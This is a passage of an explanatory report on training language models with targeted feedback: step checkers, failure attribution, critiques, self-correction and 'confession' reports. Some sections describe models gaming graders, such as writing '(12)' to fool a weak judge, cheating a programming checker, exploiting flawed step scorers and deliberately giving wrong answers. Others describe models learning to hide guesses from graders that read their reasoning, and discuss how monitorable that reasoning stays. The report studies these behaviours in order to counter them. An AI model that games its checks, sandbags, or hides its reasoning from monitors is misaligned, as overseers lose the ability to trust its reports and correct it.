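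The finer labels in this comparison specify the kind of error as well as its location, so the effect of location is not isolated. A separate experiment on toxic text isolates it better. One reward scored the toxicity of the whole output, while the other scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity. Those changes add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so the two rewards differed mainly in where they were applied. The most toxic of four outputs scored 0.192 on average before training, 0.130 after training with the single score, and 0.081 after training with the sentence scores. This is good evidence that placement itself matters, although toxicity is easier to locate than falsehood.

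Precise penalties for one fault can encourage another. When Wu and colleagues removed the truth reward and kept the other two, the share of sentences without a factual error on their development questions fell from 73.5% before training to 64.0% after. The relevance reward had discouraged background detail, so the model answered directly without using the passages and made up more facts.

### Scoring each reasoning step

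In a derivation, it is natural to look for errors in individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. They built it from GPT-4 and 800,000 human labels on solutions to competition maths problems. Labellers marked steps positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. They were mostly shown solutions that reached a wrong answer despite a high rating from the current reward model, which must have been wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

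To score a whole solution, they multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so five steps at 95% each score 77%. They then had the model choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers alone and 69.6% for a majority vote.

The training sets for those two reward models were quite different, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both learned from the same solutions. They used the large process model in place of human labellers, and the model trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. This is fairly strong evidence that step labels produce a better checker. It doesn't show that training against the checker produces a better reasoner, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement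 learning. They also graded solutions by their final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through a faulty step counted as a success.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake is the clearest example of an unjustified output that is true. An outcome reward can't distinguish it from a sound solution. Suppose a model samples eight solutions, of which two are sound, one reaches the right answer through a mistake and five are wrong. Under GRPO, all three solutions with the right answer get an advantage of about +1.29, so training makes the mistaken reasoning more likely.

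In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and had people check the steps of 200 right answers from each. Their reinforcement learning method samples many solutions, keeps the good ones and trains the model to imitate them. In testing, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

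| Training | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for the final answer | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
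| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first row, about one right answer in five contained a faulty step. That is far more than in the third row, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference between the two models. The exact percentages are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if it counted only faults that both raters saw, and 22.8% if it counted faults that either saw.

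Most of the improvement came from using a reward model to choose solutions, and a reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well as one trained on step labels. The predictions of the model trained on final answers matched human step labels better than the final-answer labels it had learned from. This is probably because a faulty step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong number, so recognising faulty steps is a good way to predict wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be particular to their dataset. It probably wouldn't hold for yes/no questions, where faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck.

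Those figures also come from a 2022 model on problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are hard to hit by luck.

### How reliable are the step checkers?

Later work has been less encouraging about learned step checkers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (October 2026) still cited two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, as showing the limits of such checkers.

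Human labels for each step are expensive. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes methods that replace them with sampling. A program has the model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from step 2 but only one of eight from step 3, step 3 probably contains the error. However, these labels come from final answers, so they can miss the errors that step labels are meant to catch. A faulty step gets a good label if the model often reaches the right answer anyway.

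Outside mathematics, it is also less clear what makes a step correct. *PRO-Step* covers models that search for documents as they reason, so its checker has to judge whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. The checker writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* checks laboratory protocols and predicts a verdict for each step, the type of error and a verdict on the whole protocol. For agents that use tools, *CatchBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which people labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. People can evidently make these judgements, at least when they have the complete record of a run.

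A checker that is good enough to evaluate a model may still make a poor reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore uses fixed programmatic checks on each step, based on the step's declared input and output types. These checks are much harder to exploit, but they cover less. For instance, they can confirm that a step returned a date, but not that the date is right.

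### Should the grader see the model's reasoning?

Current reasoning models write out long working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A process reward that scores this working can teach a model to hide its guesses. Suppose a model writes in its working, "I don't remember the year, so I'll put 1987," and then answers "1987" without expressing doubt. The sentence in the working is excellent evidence that the answer is unjustified. If a grader penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by not guessing or by not writing down that it is guessing. The second is probably easier to learn, and it leaves the developer with the same false answer and less evidence of how it arose.

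Written reasoning that looks sound may also have little to do with the answer. The RLCR model, for instance, stayed fairly well calibrated when it skipped its written analysis. Rewarding well-written reasoning could weaken the connection further, because the model would earn the reward whether or not its answer depended on that reasoning.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. However, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders did see the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed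 with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the mistake hadn't made the models harder to monitor. Grading the reasoning could plausibly make it less useful for monitoring, but a limited amount of such grading may do little damage.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by scoring only the derivation that the user receives. In the maths experiments above, the written solution was the product, and a student who reads it needs correct steps. Developers could still use a step checker to study the unscored private working. However, a model could guess in private and then write a clean derivation for the user. Scoring the visible text would not reveal the guess, but reading the private working might.

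### Finding the cause of an error

Even a penalty on exactly the right sentence can be the wrong remedy, because the fault may lie outside the model that wrote it. Suppose a system answers that a bridge opened in 1931, and the grader marks this wrong. There are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the date | Repeated attempts without documents give different years | Reward abstention or low stated confidence |
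| The search tool fetched the wrong page | The model answers correctly when given the right page | Improve the search tool or the model's queries |
| The model reasoned badly | The page contained the facts, but the model miscalculated | Penalise the faulty step |
| Another agent supplied the wrong year | The answer follows from the message the model received | Correct that agent, or add a check before others rely on it |
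| The answer key is wrong | A reliable source gives 1931 | Correct the key |

Several of these can occur together, and mistaking one for another can do harm. If the search tool was at fault, penalising the model for reporting the page accurately teaches it to ignore documents. If the model hadn't learned the date, training it on the right one could make it more likely to invent others, a risk that Gekhman and colleagues found.

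### Which agent made the mistake?

The cause of a faulty answer is hardest to find when several agents work together, since one may search the web, another write code and a third put together the answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem called Who&When. It has 184 failed runs, some from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and the rest from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

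They define a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and correcting the later actions too, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Taken literally, this definition can pick out a harmless mistake. Suppose one agent misspells a name in step 2 and corrects it in step 3, and another causes the failure by misreading a page in step 8. Correcting step 2 and everything after it would produce a success, so step 2 counts as decisive although it did no damage. In practice, the experts tried to identify the most serious mistake.

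Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the agent and step that caused the failure, either by reading the whole log at once or by going through it one step at a time. In August 2026, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5 and added their own method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows how often each approach identified the right agent and the right step without being given the correct answer to the task.

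| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025, GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the faulty step in the assembled teams' logs, which have at most ten steps. Most of the improvement since then came with the newer model. The influence graph added about 9 points for the assembled teams and 7 for Magentic-One. A model builds the graph by grouping the log's steps into actions and linking two actions wherever the later one reused something flawed from the earlier one. A second model starts from a suspect action and follows the links backwards,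 moving to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there.

The layout of the log has a surprisingly large effect on some models' accuracy. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark, but it also finds that the faulty step is much harder to identify than the responsible agent.

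Larger benchmarks avoid uncertain human labels by using deliberately inserted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose builders inserted mistakes into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. But inserted mistakes can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges fine-tuned on this benchmark beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but did so by relying on where one agent's reasoning stopped. Adding task-related reasoning after that point lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points, so they had learned very little about what causes failures.

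It may also be a mistake to look for a single faulty step. *CatchBench* describes another dataset in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run, so a developer who penalised one step in each run would leave most of the errors unpenalised.

For now, these methods seem better suited to debugging than to setting rewards. On Magentic-One, a penalty based on the best result in the table would fall on the wrong step about 70% of the time. Some of those misses probably follow a pattern, which would make them more harmful than random ones. In an example from Bakish and colleagues, a model reading the raw log picks the step where the problem becomes visible instead of the one where it began. Training on such verdicts could penalise an agent for reporting a failure that another agent had caused. Totals over many runs are more dependable. Although GPT-4o was usually wrong about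 the step, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first.

### Tracing a false claim to the training data

When a model makes a false claim from memory, the error may come from its training data. A developer with access to the data can search for documents that state the claim. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much less likely the model would have been to make the claim if a particular document had carried less weight in training. Roughly, they compare the parameter changes that training on the document would produce with those that would make the claim more likely, and a document scores highly if the two are in similar directions. Large models require heavy approximation, so the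 scores are more useful for choosing which documents to inspect than for proving what caused an output.

If the search finds many pages with the same false date, the model has probably repeated a common error, and the remedy is to correct or remove those pages. Training the model to abstain would help less, because it may be confident in the false date for much the same reason it is confident in true ones.

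When a model invents a person's birthday, there may be no training document that gives that date for that person. The documents that most influenced the answer might be ones that give other people's birthdays, which taught the model what such an answer looks like. Removing some of them might change which date the model invents, but wouldn't give it any better grounds for the answer.

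## What should a correction contain besides a score?

Even a penalty on exactly the right sentence doesn't tell a model what was wrong with it. Suppose a model states that naps help people remember what they have just learned, and cites "Harlow and Pike, 2017". The claim is true, but the paper doesn't exist. A developer could respond in at least four ways:

| Feedback | Example | What the model can learn | Main risk |
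|---|---|---|---|
| A score | −1 | This answer was worse than the others | The true claim about naps becomes less likely too |
| A corrected answer | The same claim with a real reference | What a good answer looks like | The model learns to give references it has no record of |
| A critique | "The claim is right, but this paper doesn't exist." | Which part was wrong, and why | The critique may itself be wrong |
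| A demand for grounds | "Quote the passage that supports this." | Citations need support | The model invents a quotation |

The corrected answer contains the most information, but it carries the risk that Gekhman and colleagues found when they trained models on new facts. It may also be unsupported. In customer support, developers often treat a human operator's reply as the right answer, but *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that a checking procedure could verify only 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims across 2,760 replies.

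Asking a model for its grounds is useful because the person asking doesn't need to know whether the paper exists. But a model that can invent a paper can also invent a quotation from it, so the reward has to depend on something outside the answer. In the customer-support system, a claim from an operator's reply counts toward the completeness reward only if the agent's knowledge base or tool records support it. Training the agent on examples with a structured critique of its own drafts also slightly reduced hallucinations, from 17.5% to 15.8%.

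### Turning words into a training signal

A training procedure can use a score directly, but it has to convert written feedback into changes in the probabilities of the model's outputs. The simplest way is to have the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then train it to produce the revision without the critique. This requires a model that can follow the critique. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer et al., 2022) tested this ability by asking models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded often enough to be useful.

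A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), compared summaries that a model revised with and without written feedback. The win rate was 63.9% with feedback and 59.4% without it, each with a margin of about 2 points, so the feedback made only a modest difference. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the win rate to 69.1%, still well below the 83.2% for summaries written by people.

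Developers can also train a model to write the critiques, as in *Align Anything* (2024). The original model then answers again using the critic's comments. This is cheaper than paying people, but *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training can reinforce any bias in the critiques. If a critic tends to call obscure papers fake, the original model may learn to stop citing them.

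#### Learning from revisions and critiques

Users don't attach a critique to their questions, so training has to improve the first answer, not just the revision. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the revision but usually left the first answer no better than training on single attempts did. They propose two alternatives.

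In Song and colleagues' self-distillation method, the model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes good second answers more likely in response to the original question alone. Suppose one of eight first attempts is right, and all eight second attempts are right. Comparing the second attempts with each other, as GRPO normally would, gives each an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The method instead subtracts the average score of the first attempts, 0.125, which gives each second attempt an advantage of +0.875.

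Their other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn the usual reward. In the citation example, the model would learn to write "this paper doesn't exist" after seeing its own answer. Predicting the critique provides a training signal even when every attempt fails.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, with critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and measured accuracy on the first attempt:

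| Task | Before training | Score only (GRPO) | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME24 (harder competition maths) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The gains are very large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems, and much smaller in maths. To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, and the revision method did worse. This is good evidence that the content helped, but the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from hints about the solution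 that a weaker critic, or a busy human rater, couldn't have supplied.

#### A model that has seen the feedback as teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a revised answer at all. Their method, SDPO, puts the feedback into the model's prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer. The model with the feedback acts as teacher to the same model without it. The advantage of a token is

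$$A = \ln \frac{\text{probability with the feedback}}{\text{probability without the feedback}}$$

Suppose the model originally gave the name "Harlow" a probability of 40%, but only 2% when its context included the feedback that the paper doesn't exist. The name's advantage is ln(0.02/0.4), or about −3. If the words about naps are equally likely with and without the feedback, their advantage is 0, so training doesn't change their probability. A written critique can therefore direct the penalty to the faulty part without anyone labelling tokens, as long as the model interprets the critique correctly.

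Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. To separate the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of applying it to specific tokens, they also averaged the advantages over each answer, giving every token the same number. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the content and the placement helped.

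They also compared different kinds of feedback. The correct solutions came from the model's own successful attempts at the same problem.

| What the teacher sees | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

An explanation of the fault and a corrected answer were more useful together than either was alone. Showing the teacher the original attempt lowered accuracy because it made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

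SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. It improved only slightly on GRPO for the smallest Qwen3 models, and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantages improved results for the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly worsened them for the 8-billion-parameter one. These results come from tasks with reliable automatic checks, so they don't show how well SDPO would work when a critique of a factual claim might be wrong.

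### When the correction teaches false confidence

A teacher model that can see the right answer has no reason to express doubt, and a model trained to imitate it can learn to leave doubt out too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often models used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". On a set of hard maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used these words about 183 times per response when working alone, but about 9 times when it could see a full solution.

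They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct solutions of each kind:

| Training examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Correct solutions written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct solutions written with the full solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the examples were correct, but training on those written with help made the model much worse. The model learned to reason as though it already had the answer. SDPO with full solutions caused a similar problem, lowering the model's accuracy on AIME24 by about 40%. The loss was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up, without the long working before it.

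The shorter solutions might have lacked useful steps as well as expressions of doubt. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words directly during GRPO, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell again, though less than with SDPO, which suggests that suppressing doubt is part of the cause. An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found that models trained on solutions without expressed doubt also corrected themselves less often.

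This seems to conflict with Hübotter and colleagues' finding that SDPO makes answers both shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the variety of problems. Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry questions fall into six types, so a model can learn a direct method for each. The maths training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems are new, so the model still has to detect when an approach is failing.

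The same thing could happen with the false citation. If the teacher is given the real reference, it will state it without hesitation, and the student will learn to sound equally sure of something it has no record of. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy in maths, not invented references, but they warn that such training may produce wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. The risk is lower if the critique is only that the paper doesn't exist, because the model then has no replacement to copy.

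### Rewarding self-correction

If a model could find its own mistakes, it wouldn't need a critic after training. A reward for correcting wrong answers must not also encourage the model to change right ones. To avoid this, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) uses a method called SCoRe, which rewards the change in correctness between two attempts.

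The model answers a problem, is asked to look for errors without learning whether there are any, and answers again. In the first stage of training, the developers improve the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. In the second stage they reward both attempts, and the second attempt earns

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the second attempt earns:

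| First attempt | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −2 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0 |

In both rows, getting the second attempt right is worth 3 points more than getting it wrong. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep a right answer as strongly as to fix a wrong one. If the first attempt also received credit for the bonus, though, the model could score higher by starting with a mistake it could fix.

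On MATH, SCoRe's self-correction training raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5% and cut the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving right answers alone. After training, the model's second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than its first.

Supervised training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at correcting itself. A model's mistakes may differ from those in its training examples, so it needs practice correcting its own.

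Later work suggests that outside feedback during training still helps. In Song and colleagues' maths experiment, rewarding a model's self-critiques according to whether the revision succeeded added little. Also training the model to predict a larger model's critiques helped much more when it later revised its own answers. The improvement levelled off after a few rounds, so asking a model to keep checking itself won't remove all its errors.

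### When the objection is wrong

A user may object to a real citation as well as a false one. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites work by Laban et al. and Sharma et al. in which models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Raters' preference for agreement may contribute to this, but it can't fully explain it. Agolli also cites a study by Huang et al. in which models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones.

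Training on corrections could make a model more likely to give up right answers when criticised. Developers usually write critiques of wrong answers, so a model can score well in training by assuming that every objection is right. Song and colleagues, for example, normally ended the exchange when the first answer was correct, so the model had few chances to practise defending a right answer. They aimed to improve first answers, but a developer who wants a model to handle objections would need different data.

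How much an objection should count depends on how selective the person making it is. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a citation is real. If users object to 90% of false citations and 10% of real ones, an objection should lower its confidence to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%$$

and the model should withdraw the citation unless it can check it. If users object to half of all citations regardless of whether they are real, the objection carries no information, and the model's confidence should stay at 80%.

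A correction scheme should include user objections to correct answers, and reward the model for giving a correct final answer rather than for changing its answer. It should also vary how confidently users object and whether they give evidence. Otherwise the model may learn to give way to forceful objections and ignore hesitant ones, or to reject every objection.

Models do seem to have a confidence signal that corrections could build on. Agolli describes a study by Kumaran and others in which the probabilities that a model assigned to its answer predicted whether it would change that answer after contrary advice. The model changed its answer readily when its confidence was below a certain level and resisted changing it above that level. But the models also gave contrary advice more weight than the evidence justified.

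### Should a model obey its own doubts?

An objection can also come from the part of a system that checks the system's work. Agolli considers an agent that concludes a piece of software has a security flaw, but also judges that its evidence doesn't justify this conclusion. Philosophers call this combination *epistemic akrasia*.

One remedy is a veto, a rule that the agent must withdraw any conclusion it rejects in its self-assessment. Agolli points out that rationality doesn't clearly require this. Even philosophers who agree that akrasia is irrational disagree about whether the agent should give up the conclusion or the doubt. The better argument for a veto is practical. If the agent's doubts are usually right and it can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do best by acting on all of them.

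Agolli replies that an AI system might be able to distinguish justified conclusions from unjustified ones even if its self-assessments don't reflect this. Information inside the system could influence which conclusions it keeps without reaching the process that judges whether they are justified. In Agolli's example, a reviewer has warned about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on faulty reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. The system earns 1 point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses 1 for keeping a faulty one, and gets 0 for dropping either. An internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the faulty ones.

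| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Faulty conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| The same, with a veto | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment in the last row has no access to the signal, but it uses a separate check and correctly judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. A veto based on it still lowers the score, because the veto changes only the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those conclusions are sound. A checker that is accurate overall can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent.

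However, the self-assessment's doubts are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are faulty, but only 1 of the 39 that it approves. Agolli therefore proposes that a doubt should prompt a check, and should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves its judgement when it and the self-assessment disagree. For the citation, the agent could look up the paper. If it couldn't, it could tell the user that it hadn't confirmed the reference, or wait before taking an action that would be hard to undo.

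#### Does error information fail to reach self-assessment?

Agolli cites a study by Orgad and others in which a probe of one model's internal activations separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a score of 0.74. Agolli also cites work by Wang and others in which models' stated confidence didn't guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties made abstaining the best choice. In a study by Lindsey, even under the most favourable conditions, the most capable models recognised concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations only about 20% of the time.

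This shows that a model can contain information that its self-reports don't fully reflect, but not that the model uses that information to decide which conclusions to keep, as Agolli's argument requires. The probe also detected right answers, while the argument requires a signal of sound reasoning. Agolli acknowledges both gaps and notes that these probes transferred poorly between datasets.

The 1,000-case example also uses a stronger signal than the evidence supports. A yes/no signal with those rates would score 0.95, whereas the probe scored 0.85 on the same measure. In the example, the signal is worth following only if it is more than nine times as common in sound cases as in faulty ones. The argument therefore shows that a veto could do harm, but not that one does in any current system.

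Agolli objects to rewarding a model when its answers and self-assessments agree, because the model can earn the reward by approving everything it writes. Agolli cites a study by Africa and Ting in which models whose own grades determined their rewards gave themselves higher grades without a matching gain in accuracy. A developer should instead reward a self-assessment for being right, judged by evidence that didn't come from the model.

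### Rewarding an admission separately from the fault

A model may have the information it needs to report a fault but no incentive to report it. Suppose an answer with an invented citation fools the grader and earns 1 point. If admitting the invention would lower the score to 0, training will discourage the admission. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem.

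After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that was rewarded for an answer with an invented citation can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it invented the citation.

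The judge doesn't have access to the truth, so a model might try to fool it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the grader, so it scores higher by cheating. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of success, the model does better by confessing honestly as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This seems likely, because the model can point to the line where it cheated, and the judge only has to check that line.

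OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, which made the judge worse at detecting failures in the answers. But the confessions became more accurate during training, and eventually they reported nearly all of these failures.

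#### Results and limits

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in 50% of cases and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

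Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, the model was more likely to clearly admit bad behavior, where before it had often said it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a penalty for scoring too high. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them.

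Confessions don't discourage the fault, because confessing it doesn't lower the answer's reward. OpenAI presents them mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Confessions may also miss problems that their format doesn't cover. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning, although several of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing.

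Training honest confessions could also affect ordinary answers, because both come from the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to do the honest reporting, which the developer switches off while the main model answers. It also describes earlier work in which training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions made them more likely to admit hidden objectives. That result is encouraging, although a model can only admit mistakes it can recognise.

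The main problem with using confessions against hallucination is that a model may not know it is wrong. OpenAI found that almost all the faults confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A model may be able to report that it invented "Harlow and Pike, 2017" to satisfy a request for sources, but it probably can't if it assigns the reference a high probability for the same reasons it does real ones.

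A model that doesn't know whether a paper it cited exists might still be able to report that it gave the reference from memory and didn't look it up. That report would be true whether or not the paper exists, and a judge could check it against the record of the model's searches. A developer could therefore reward a model for admitting that a claim is unjustified even when neither the model nor the judge knows whether the claim is false.

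## Must feedback express blame or another attitude toward the system?

A developer can penalise a model for inventing the citation "Harlow and Pike, 2017" and reward it for admitting that it made the citation up. Among people, penalties and admissions usually come with blame. Someone who catches a colleague inventing a source will mark the source as fake and probably think less of the colleague. Separating four responses that people often combine helps show whether training a model involves anything similar.

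| Response | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "This paper doesn't exist." | To record whether the output meets a standard |
| A reliability estimate | "About a third of the references it gives from memory are invented." | To predict how often future outputs will meet the standard |
| An attitude | Disapproval or resentment of the model | To respond to what the model is like, or to how it treated someone |
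| A training signal | A reward of −1 | To change the model's parameters |

Finding an error in an output, assessing the system that produced it, blaming the system and changing it through training can each occur without the others. A librarian can establish that a cited paper doesn't exist without knowing that a machine wrote the reference. A developer can publish a model's error rate without changing the model. A user can be furious with a model whose parameters never change. If a program fails to find the cited paper in a database, an automated training run can make the model less likely to produce that reference, without anyone disapproving of the model.

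### Why a penalty needs no attitude behind it

The overnight run is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a GRPO update doesn't take the engineer's state of mind as an input. A reward of −1 changes the parameters by the same amount whether the engineer who set it was angry or calm. Anger can affect the update only by leading the engineer to choose a different number, and GRPO may cancel that difference when it rescales the rewards within a group.

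Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, defended a more general view in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that reward in deep reinforcement learning is best understood as strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. He rejected two common descriptions of reward, as something a model wants and as the developer's way of telling it what is good. In one of his examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins, not about the button.

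On this view, the penalty for the invented citation changes the system without communicating anything to it. Similarly, a late frost that kills the seedlings that flowered early makes the next generation flower later.

Turner's argument doesn't rule out a model that cares about reward. He thought this unlikely to happen by default, but a model can learn facts about its own training and might come to act on them. A developer can also state the scoring rule in a prompt. When Kalai and colleagues did this, models abstained more as the stated credit for abstaining rose, so they were responding to a description of the reward. Those prompts described only the terms of the test and contained no judgement of the model. A written critique is a harder case because its wording reaches the model. A scornful correction might change token probabilities differently from a neutral one, but only experiments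 can show whether it does.

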